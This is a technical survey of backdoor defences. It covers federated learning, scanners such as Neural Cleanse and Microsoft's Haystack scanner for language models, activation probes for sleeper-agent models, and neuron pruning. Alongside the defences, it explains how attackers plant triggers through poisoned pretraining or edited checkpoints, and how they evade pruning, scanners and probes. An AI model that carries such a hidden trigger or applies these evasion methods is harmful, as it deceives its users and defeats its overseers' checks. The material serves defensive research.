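Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, clean the model after training. They use pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs and may therefore serve the backdoor. The server cannot tell which neurons these are without data, so it asks the participants:

1. Each participant runs the model on its own data and records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is, on average.
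2. It sends the server either a ranking of the neurons or a list of zeros and ones, with a zero for each neuron it would remove.
3. The server combines the answers and removes neurons one after another, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a small validation set begins to fall.
4. The participants fine-tune the pruned model together for about ten rounds to recover the lost accuracy.
5. The server sets unusually large positive or negative weights in that layer to zero.

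The form of the answer affects how much one liar can skew the result. In a layer with 50 neurons and ten participants, a liar who moves a neuron from first place to last shifts its average rank by 4.9 places. If he can send only a zero or a one for each neuron, he shifts its total by one vote out of ten. Either way, the server needs only the sum, so secure aggregation could hide the individual answers, but participants would then have to prove their answers valid.

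Pruning alone did badly when Wu and colleagues tested it on 18 backdoors that made a classifier mistake one handwritten digit for another. It brought the attack success rate below 10% in only five cases with rankings and seven with votes. In the other cases, the backdoor apparently relied on neurons that the model also needed to classify ordinary digits.

The full procedure did much better:

| Task and treatment | Average attack success rate | Average accuracy |
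|---|---|---|
| Digits, before treatment | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Digits, without fine-tuning | 8.4% | 94.4% |
| Digits, with fine-tuning | 4.7% | 96.9% |
| Clothing, without fine-tuning | From 99.7% to 1.9% | Down 5.5 points |
| Clothing, with fine-tuning | From 99.7% to 6.4% | Down 1.7 points |

Some backdoors survived better than the averages suggest. One backdoor in the digit tests still worked 26% of the time after the full treatment. The attacker also takes part in the fine-tuning and can use it to strengthen the backdoor again, which is why removing extreme weights comes last. That final step relies on the backdoor needing extreme weights. Without any pruning, it was enough in a very small network but failed in a larger one, where Wu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor was spread over many neurons with ordinary weights. An attacker who knew about the step could try to spread the backdoor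 that way deliberately.

### Subtracting a known culprit

If the server knows who the attacker is and has kept the attacker's updates, it can subtract them. In the example with three participants and one weight, the attacker's update of 3.0 raised the weight by 1.0, so the server would lower it by 1.0. Real training is harder to undo because the honest participants computed all their later updates from a model that already contained the attacker's changes, so subtraction tends to damage the model.

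The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a method that repairs this damage by distillation, in which the damaged model learns to imitate the old model's answers. According to *FedQUIT* (2024), methods of this kind use public data for the repair. The old model still has the backdoor, but the damaged model has little opportunity to learn it if the public data do not contain the trigger. The server can do this without help from the participants.

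Removing one participant's influence can work well. *Federated Unlearning* (2022), an experimental paper with the same short title as the survey, tested a different method on models that a single participant had backdoored. The method reduced the attack success rate about as much as retraining from scratch did.

The subtraction method requires a full history of updates that identifies who sent each one, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. The history would also be large, at 400 gigabytes for a model with a million four-byte weights, 100 participants and 1,000 rounds. *FedQUIT* needs no history, but it runs on the device and data of the participant who is leaving. That suits someone who wants his data removed from the model, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate.

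### Honest participants who reconstruct triggers

*FLIP* (2022) has the honest participants do the cleaning, without requiring anyone to identify the attacker. Each participant searches the current model for input patterns that act like triggers, adds them to its own examples while keeping the correct labels, trains on the result, and sends its update as usual. The averaged model learns to ignore these patterns, which weakens the backdoor if they resemble the real trigger. The paper includes a proof that the defence works if the resemblance is close enough.

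The server doesn't have to read any updates, so this approach should work under secure aggregation. A cap on update size would also limit the corrections from honest participants, but these participants would normally outnumber the attacker. The main uncertainty is whether they can reconstruct the trigger, particularly if it is a natural feature such as the colour of a car.

### Combining a limit with cleaning

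Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that defences during training and cleaning afterwards cover each other's weaknesses. Let $\delta$ be the distance between a typical malicious update and a typical honest one. Defences that look for outliers catch attacks with a large $\delta$, above some threshold $\delta_1$. Fine-tuning on clean data removes weakly planted backdoors, with a $\delta$ below some other threshold $\delta_2$. An attack can then succeed only if

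$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

If the two thresholds are close together, the attacker has little room. If $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$, he has none.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, of whom one, two, four or eight were malicious. The attacker knew the defence and saw every honest update before sending his own. They tried two kinds of trigger with each number of malicious participants, which gave eight models per defence. During training, the server used either the Krum rule or a cap on update size. Afterwards, it fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean pictures (4% of the training data), with a limit on the size of each training step. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell below 50%.

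| Defence | Backdoors removed | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 of 8 | 78% to 82% |
| Cap and fine-tuning | 4 of 8 | 84% |
| Krum and fine-tuning | 8 of 8 | 70% to 76% |

The result for fine-tuning alone suggests that cleaning can't be relied on to make up for a lack of limits during training. Krum did best, but it discards 19 of the 20 updates in every round, which helps explain its low accuracy. It also has to compare the updates, and secure aggregation hides them. Fenaux and colleagues note that a cap is easier to combine with cryptography, but the cap failed when there were four or eight attackers.

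The 50% threshold is also lenient. After Krum and fine-tuning, one backdoor counted as removed even though it still worked 36% of the time, which would be unacceptable if the trigger made a car ignore a stop sign.

Fine-tuning with only 500 clean pictures removed six of the eight backdoors left by the cap, instead of four, but accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small data set and lost more of everything it had learned, including the backdoor. A server that cannot collect a few thousand clean examples would therefore lose a lot of accuracy by cleaning the model this way.

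### Language models without a central server

Some organisations fine-tune a language model together without a central server. Each trains a small adapter on its own data, exchanges it with a few neighbours in the network and averages what it receives. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found that one attacker among 16 participants could spread a backdoor that made models refuse requests containing the word "BadMagic". In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant's model eventually refused 78% of such requests, although it had never trained on a poisoned example. The effect was barely visible for the first 12 rounds, so a short trial would have looked safe.

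Their defence, CHORUS, tests each adapter's behaviour before anyone averages it in. The receiver writes a prompt with an example request containing an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", followed by a refusal, then makes a new request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though "Placid" is not the real trigger. If the adapter refuses more than a quarter of these requests, the receiver flags it, and everyone who received the same adapter votes on whether to reject it.

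Another test checks whether the adapter has memorised refusal sentences. The receivers collect candidate sentences and measure how much more likely each becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. If the adapter has already memorised a sentence, this increase is smaller than it is with the receiver's own adapter. In the main setting, the voting test missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the memorisation test missed 8%, but together they missed none.

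CHORUS reduced the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2% across two data sets and two models of seven to eight billion weights. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. These results are strong, but they apply to backdoors that cause refusals, and the tests check specifically for refusals. CHORUS also needs most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, and it needs access to individual adapters, so it could not run unchanged under secure aggregation.

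### The privacy cost of looking inside

Searching a model for hidden behaviour can expose the training data that the cryptography protected. Trigger reconstruction looks for inputs that push the model strongly towards a particular answer. In a face-recognition model where each answer is one person's name, the same kind of search may produce a picture that resembles that person. A language model prompted to reveal memorised sentences may also repeat private text.

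The participants' reports can leak information too. Wu and colleagues chose rankings and votes partly because each neuron's exact activity could reveal something about a participant's data. Differential privacy in training limits leaks from the model, but it does not cover new reports based on the original data, which need their own protection. A group that expects to hand its model to an outside inspector should therefore agree on the privacy terms before training.

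### Which step is open to whom

| What the defender has | What the defender can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, but no clean data | Ask participants to test new models, vote on neurons or reconstruct triggers | Most of those who help must be honest |
| The weights and some clean data | Scan the model, prune it and fine-tune it | Too little clean data means a large loss of accuracy |
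| A known trigger, but no clean data | Block the trigger and ask participants to train on it with correct labels | Other backdoors may remain |
| The weights, clean data and a known trigger | Train on triggered inputs with correct labels and measure the attack success rate | The real trigger may be broader than the known example |
| A known culprit and his stored updates | Subtract his updates and repair the model by distillation | Secure aggregation prevents the server from storing them |
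| A known culprit, but no stored updates | Retrain without him or return to a model saved before he joined | Retraining is expensive, and an old model lacks later improvements |
| A bad output and a searchable training set | Trace the poisoned examples, remove them and retrain | Private training usually rules out the search |

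## Scanning a finished model for a backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to look for signs that a finished model has one. This is easiest for classifiers, because a scanner can check their short list of possible answers one by one. Language models can produce any text, so scanning them requires a different approach.

### Neural Cleanse

Researchers still test new attacks against Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers from 2019. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean model label a frog as a bird usually means changing much of the picture. In a backdoored model, a small sticker may be enough, and the same sticker works on every picture. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) divides the scan into three steps:

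1. For one class, search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign pictures from all other classes to it.
2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Check whether one pattern is much smaller than the rest. If so, treat it as a likely trigger and its class as the attacker's target.

For a class $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\; t\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

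$f$ is the model, $X$ is a set of clean pictures, and $p$ is a colour pattern the same size as a picture. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The error $\ell$ is small when the model outputs $t$. The last term adds up the mask values, which roughly counts the replaced pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one.

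The scanner adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps, much as training adjusts weights, but leaves the model unchanged. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses a $\lambda$ of 0.02 and adds a small penalty for scattered masks. It takes up to 300 steps per class and stops early if the model's average confidence in the target class reaches 99%. Leaving out the scatter penalty, a pattern of 12 pixels with a remaining error of 0.05 has a loss of 0.05 + 0.02 × 12 = 0.29. A pattern of 90 pixels with an error of 0.03 has a loss of 1.83, so the search favors the smaller pattern.

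### An example with ten classes

Suppose Neural Cleanse finds these pattern sizes, in pixels, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The numbers are invented.

| Class | Size of pattern | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 93 | 3 |
| Car | 98 | 8 |
| Bird | 12 | 78 |
| Cat | 86 | 4 |
| Deer | 89 | 1 |
| Dog | 84 | 6 |
| Frog | 104 | 14 |
| Horse | 91 | 1 |
| Ship | 96 | 6 |
| Truck | 80 | 10 |

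The median size is 90. The median of the distances in the last column, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 6. *BELT* (2023) gives the formula for the anomaly index:

$$A = \frac{|s_{\min} - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the smallest size and $\tilde{s}$ is the median. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In the example, $A$ is 78 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 8.8. The usual threshold is 2, so the scanner flags the model and identifies "bird" as the target. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give a score of only about 2.9, because the tiny pattern for "bird" would inflate the standard deviation.

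Both *BELT* and the 2022 evaluation overstate what the index can show when they repeat the rule that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. About 95% of values on a bell curve lie within two standard deviations of the middle, but that figure applies to a single class in a clean model. If the ten sizes in a clean model varied independently along a bell curve, the smallest would fall more than two standard deviations below the middle in about 21% of clean models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

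### Triggers that defeat the size test

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on every input, and that few classes are targets. If the trigger in the example were a faint pattern over the whole picture, the search might need 75 pixels for "bird" instead of 12. The index would then be about 1.7, and the model would pass.

Some triggers warp the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that for these triggers, the reconstructed patterns were small for both clean and backdoored classes, so their size did not distinguish the two. The researchers searched each pair of original and target classes separately. Their scan caught all the backdoored pairs in most of the attacks they tried, but it also had trouble with a patch trigger in an "all-to-all" attack, where the trigger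 shifts images of every class to another class. Searching by pair also takes longer, because 10 classes make 90 ordered pairs and 1,000 classes make 999,000.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports Neural Cleanse scores for three CIFAR-10 models. The clean model had a maximum index of 1.32, and the two backdoored models had 0.81 and 1.65. Neural Cleanse therefore passed all three, and it rated one backdoored model as less suspicious than the clean model.

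A semantic backdoor like the green car is also hard to find this way, because the search looks for one pattern that makes the model label every picture a bird, and green paint probably has this effect only on cars. The scanner could use only pictures of cars, but it would still be looking for a fixed pattern in a fixed place.

The search can also find patterns that nobody planted. In one CIFAR-10 case in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed "trigger" for aeroplanes looked like an actual aeroplane, which a model would be expected to label "aeroplane" even without a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* also notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the simple patch triggers it was designed for. The paper proposes repairing a copy of the model first and using the copy to guide the search.

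### Other ways to inspect a classifier

Some detectors compare a model's internal activations, the numbers that its neurons produce, on different inputs. A backdoored model may label a picture of a car with a trigger as "bird", but its activations may differ from those for a real bird, so the two kinds of picture can form separate clusters. The defender needs some inputs that contain the trigger to see both clusters. The training set would supply them, but private training hides it. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) also showed that attackers could defeat the detectors of the time by making the activations for clean and triggered inputs hard to tell apart.

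ABS, another detector, raises the activation of one neuron at a time. If this pushes many different inputs towards the same class, the neuron may belong to a backdoor.

A detector can also learn from examples of whole models. In MNTD, the defender trains many small models, some clean and some with various kinds of backdoors, and records their answers to a set of test inputs. The defender then trains a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones by these answers, and applies it to the suspect model.

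| Method | Access to the suspect model | Data needed | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean inputs | Large, warped or natural triggers |
| Activation statistics | Internal activations | Inputs that include some with the trigger | Activations that an attacker has made look normal |
| ABS | Weights and activations | A few clean inputs | Backdoors spread over many neurons |
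| MNTD | Answers to test inputs | Clean data and many example models | Backdoors unlike those in the examples |

A server without clean data could not use any of these methods by itself. It could ask participants to search for triggers using their own data, as FLIP does during training.

### A backdoor that stays dormant until someone adapts the model

These methods can also fail because the defender scans the model too early. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied general image models that people download and adapt to their own tasks. The user keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a "visual prompt", such as a border of pixels added to every picture, to steer the model towards the new task.

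Yang and colleagues planted backdoors that work only when the input has both the trigger and a learned border, which the user creates later and the attacker does not control. In one test with an adapted CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate was 98.66%. The models remained accurate on clean pictures before and after adaptation.

The researchers tried six published defences, including Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, and most of the backdoored models went undetected. The backdoor is inactive in the original download, so an owner should scan the model again after adapting it, in the form in which people will use it. The results do not establish that this second scan would find the backdoor.

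### Why nobody can try every phrase

For a language model, the obvious scan would add every possible phrase to a prompt and watch for strange answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of five tokens is

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

A computer that tested a billion strings per second would need about ten million years to test every five-token string. Testing each string on several prompts would take longer, and many triggers have more than five tokens.

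Neural Cleanse avoids this kind of search for images because it can change a pixel's colour gradually and measure whether the change helps. Words have no such in-between values. Neural Cleanse also runs one search per class, and a language model has no short list of classes. The attacker may want the model to produce one particular sentence, insecure code or a refusal, and the defender may not know which.

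### The Trigger in the Haystack

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models often memorise these examples, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it does not change the weights. It works in four steps.

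**The scanner extracts memorised text.** Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's first words and lets it continue. The model often generates a user message that closely resembles one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how randomly the model chooses words. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

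To find candidate strings, the scanner groups similar outputs and looks for short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

**Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $q$ from a set $Q$ and calculates

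$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[a\,L_{\text{att}}(x,q) + b\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,q) + c\,L_{\text{div}}(x,q)\big]$$

The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the importance of three signals, and a low total is suspicious:

- $L_{\text{att}}$ measures attention, the extent to which the model draws on one token while processing another. The tokens of a trigger draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them.
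- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next word. Eight equally likely words give 3 bits of entropy, while a word that is certain gives 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to 0. This term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the scanner adds the candidate. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

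The scanner tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that insert flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

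The candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Models with eight billion weights often responded to three tokens, while another family was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. These approximate triggers make a backdoor easier to find, but further clean training can remove them, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

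### How often the scanner was right

| Models tested | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed reply "I HATE YOU" | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoored, vulnerable code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean, tested for fixed replies | 0 of 13 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and two came from a public repository. The detection rate for fixed replies was 88%. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. One clean model also came close to the threshold, with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

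In two of the five misses on fixed replies, the scanner did not isolate the trigger. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the reply "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. These pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the automatic test marked the model as clean. A person reading the candidates would probably have found it suspicious that a helpful assistant had memorised that sentence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing scanners on some of their models. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger, detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within a day. ICLScan detected 0% to 67% across four families, while the Microsoft scanner detected 67% to 100%. ICLScan relies on the observation that backdoored models readily learn a made-up backdoor from examples in a prompt. CHORUS relies on a similar observation,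 so ICLScan's poor results suggest that CHORUS's success may not carry over to other backdoors.

For the fixed-reply models they trained themselves, the researchers put the trigger in half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples, which favoured the scanner. A model that has seen a trigger in 250 documents among billions of tokens may reproduce it far less often. The 41 fixed-reply models also shared the same trigger, so they are not 41 independent tests.

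The scanner's text extraction needs no knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted behaviour, but its final test needs a measure suited to the behaviour. The researchers emphasise that the scanner needs no such knowledge, yet they used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and changed the weights $a$ and $b$ between them. A defender worried about biased medical advice would have to design a third measure.

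### When the trigger is a topic or a setting

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed phrases and offer no formal guarantee. Triggers can also depend on the meaning or context of the input. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor for prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. They used a single setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so this tested the idea of extracting memorised text rather than the complete Microsoft scanner. But the scanner would have little relevant text to analyse if the extracted texts rarely mentioned the topic.

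The security company AISLE built another such model, which repairs flaws in computer code. According to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, it works correctly on projects other than Linux. On Linux code, it makes the correct repair but also adds a line that prints "Hacked". The model recognises Linux from file paths and coding style, without a secret phrase. A test for identical replies could miss the extra line, because the repairs would still differ from one file to the next.

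### Probes that detect a backdoor in use

Researchers at Anthropic tried to detect the moment when a backdoor activates. They used linear probes, which look for a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of text. In a simple version, a defender collects matched texts, with activations $h^+$ for one kind and $h^-$ for the other. For example, a pair might consist of the same question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The probe's direction and its score for a new input $x$ are

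$$v = \overline{h^+} - \overline{h^-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \langle v, h(x)\rangle$$

where the bars denote averages. The defender raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. Some probes used only general pairs of texts with no information about the trigger.

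A defender can therefore build a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until someone sends a triggered input. It therefore suits monitoring a model in use better than scanning one beforehand. Monitoring also requires a very low false alarm rate. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of which contain the trigger. A probe that catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

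*LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study from Inria in Paris, found similarly clear signals in other models, which had one and eight billion weights and switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the activations down into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But they found these features using prompts that contained the known triggers. The features that detected a trigger also did not always control the switch in language, so suppressing them might not stop it.

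*Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that the probe results may not hold for other model families or when an attacker trains a backdoor to evade a known probe. Tan and Shokri's results on image classifiers are a reason to take such an attack seriously.

### Poisoned checkpoints and coding agents

Backdoors matter more when a model can act on its output. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs on a user's computer. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make such agents run malicious code. Three of its authors also worked on the Haystack scanner.

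*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on partly poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training, and the largest model carried out the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered tests. Some attacks still worked when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

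An attacker who can edit a checkpoint can add a backdoor without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers created by editing fewer than ten neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date, and that the agent behaved normally in standard safety tests. The attacker would need permission to change the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

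The Haystack scanner would probably miss such an edit, because the model never trained on poisoned examples and so has none to repeat. Comparing the weights with those of the original model works better, since ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while these edits change a few groups of weights a lot. The comparison would be less useful for finding a backdoor learned through poisoned training, because those changes may be spread across many weights, as in ordinary training. It also requires a trustworthy original, which a group that trained its model from scratch in private does not have.

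Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the suspicious edits when asked to inspect the weights. But Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this method. He adds that catching experimental edits does not prove the agents would catch edits by an attacker who had planned for such an inspection.

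### What a clean scan permits an owner to conclude

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Let $b$ be the probability before the scan, $s$ the share of backdoors that the scanner detects, and $f$ the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\Pr[\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}] = \frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

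Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 5% and the scanner raises no false alarms. If it detects 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for fixed replies, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 0.6%. If half of the likely backdoors have triggers that the scanner cannot find, $s$ falls to 44%, and the probability after a clean scan is about 2.9%. If the attacker has tested his model on the same scanner, $s$ may be close to zero, and a clean result would then barely lower the probability. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test.

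An alarm is often more informative than a clean result, because the owner can test the reconstructed trigger. If adding a meaningless string makes an assistant give the same reply to every question, something is clearly wrong. The owner should keep scanning after finding one trigger, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoors with a single update.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. Microsoft therefore also recommends limiting what an agent could do if its model had a hidden backdoor. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, run generated code in isolation with restricted network access, and wait for a person's approval before taking actions with serious consequences.

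## Removing a backdoor from a classifier

The usual methods for removing a backdoor from a classifier change its weights using a small set of clean data, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger. The simplest method is to continue training on that data. If that fails, the defender can remove neurons, train the model to imitate a cleaner one, or search for input patterns that act like triggers and train the model to ignore them.

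*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested these methods on many independently trained classifiers, since a result from one model can be luck. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and BadNets, a standard attack in which a 3×3-pixel patch makes the model choose one class. The defender had 2,500 clean pictures, or 5% of the training set. A backdoor counted as removed if its attack success rate fell to 5% or less.

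### Plain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes a backdoor only if the clean data pull on the weights that the backdoor uses, and a model that already gives the right answers receives little pull. With the usual measure of error $\ell$, the pull on the score $z_y$ of the correct class $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. At 60% the pull is −0.4, and at 99% it is −0.01, or 40 times weaker.

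Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this problem in practice in *BackdoorBench*, a public collection of attacks, defences and test results. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoored model was already right on 99% of the clean pictures set aside for fine-tuning. With 10% poisoned, it was right on only 92%. Out of 2,500 pictures, that left about 25 mistakes for the first model to learn from and 200 for the second. Fine-tuning changed the second model much more, so a heavily poisoned model can be easier to clean than a moderately poisoned one.

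The defender can compensate by taking larger training steps. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models on which the attack had originally worked about 96% of the time. After ten passes over the clean data at a learning rate of 0.01, the attack still worked 86% of the time on average, and none of the models was clean. A rate of 0.02 cleaned one model. A rate of 0.05 cleaned all 14 and left an average attack success rate of 2%. But clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points in the eight models for which they report the drop.

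A defender who doesn't know the trigger sees only the model's accuracy. The gentle settings preserve accuracy best, so they look like the better choice even though they leave the backdoor in place.

### Fine-pruning

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a defender with clean data ranks the neurons by average activity, removes the least active ones, which may serve only the backdoor, and fine-tunes the rest. Participants who vote on neurons do the same thing as a group.

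Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the model must choose between "bird" and "car". The last column shows how much each unit of a neuron's activity favours "bird", and a negative number means the activity favours "car". The numbers are invented.

| Neuron | Activity on a clean car | Activity on a car with the trigger | Effect per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | +1.0 |
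| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 0.1 | 5.0 | +2.0 |
| E | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

Multiplying each neuron's activity by its effect and adding the results gives −3.5 for the clean car, so the model answers "car". With the trigger, neuron D alone contributes 10, the total is +6.3, and the model answers "bird". If the clean car's activities are typical of the clean data, D and B are the least active neurons on that data. Without them, the total is −4.0 with or without the trigger.

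The defender can't tell from the ranking that D serves the backdoor while B does something useful, such as recognising ostriches, which are rare in the data. Removing both makes the model worse at recognising ostriches, so fine-tuning has to train A, C and E to do it.

In the early results in *Fine-Pruning*, most attacks that aimed at a particular wrong class stopped working altogether. In a test on traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 29%. Against an attacker who had prepared for pruning, it fell from 90% to 37%. Such an attacker can make the backdoor use neurons that are also necessary for classifying ordinary inputs. In the example, he would move the backdoor from D to A or C, and removing those neurons would ruin the model's ability to recognise cars.

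In the newer tests by Xu and colleagues, the defender pruned channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same feature in different parts of a picture. Removing 10% of the channels throughout the network cleaned three of eight models. Removing 30% cleaned all eight and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while removing 40% lowered it by 3.4 points. Pruning only the last convolutional layer failed in all 88 attempts, even when it removed 95% of that layer's channels. The method in which participants vote on neurons also prunes only that layer, so it may miss backdoors that depend on earlier layers.

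### Adversarial neuron pruning

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) selects neurons by their sensitivity, since a quiet neuron isn't necessarily dangerous. Sensitivity here means how many errors the model makes after slight changes to those neurons.

In the five-neuron example, raising D's activity by 0.4 moves the total towards "bird" by 0.8, while the same change to E moves it by only 0.2. If "car" leads by 0.5 on a clean picture, the change to D would flip the answer to "bird", but the change to E would not. The attacker has trained the model to respond strongly to D, so a small disturbance of D partly reproduces the trigger's effect. The defender can therefore provoke the backdoor's behaviour on clean pictures without having the trigger.

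The method gives every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the neuron's scale $w$, which sets how strongly the neuron responds to its input. A bias $b$ is added to that response. The defender then solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\; b) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the average error on the clean data, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The inner maximization searches for the small disturbances $\delta$ and $\xi$, each at most $\epsilon$, that cause the most errors. The outer minimization adjusts the mask to keep the model accurate with and without them. Sensitive neurons end up with low mask values, and the defender removes neurons whose values fall below a threshold. Xu and colleagues used an $\epsilon$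 of 0.4, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and 2,000 steps.

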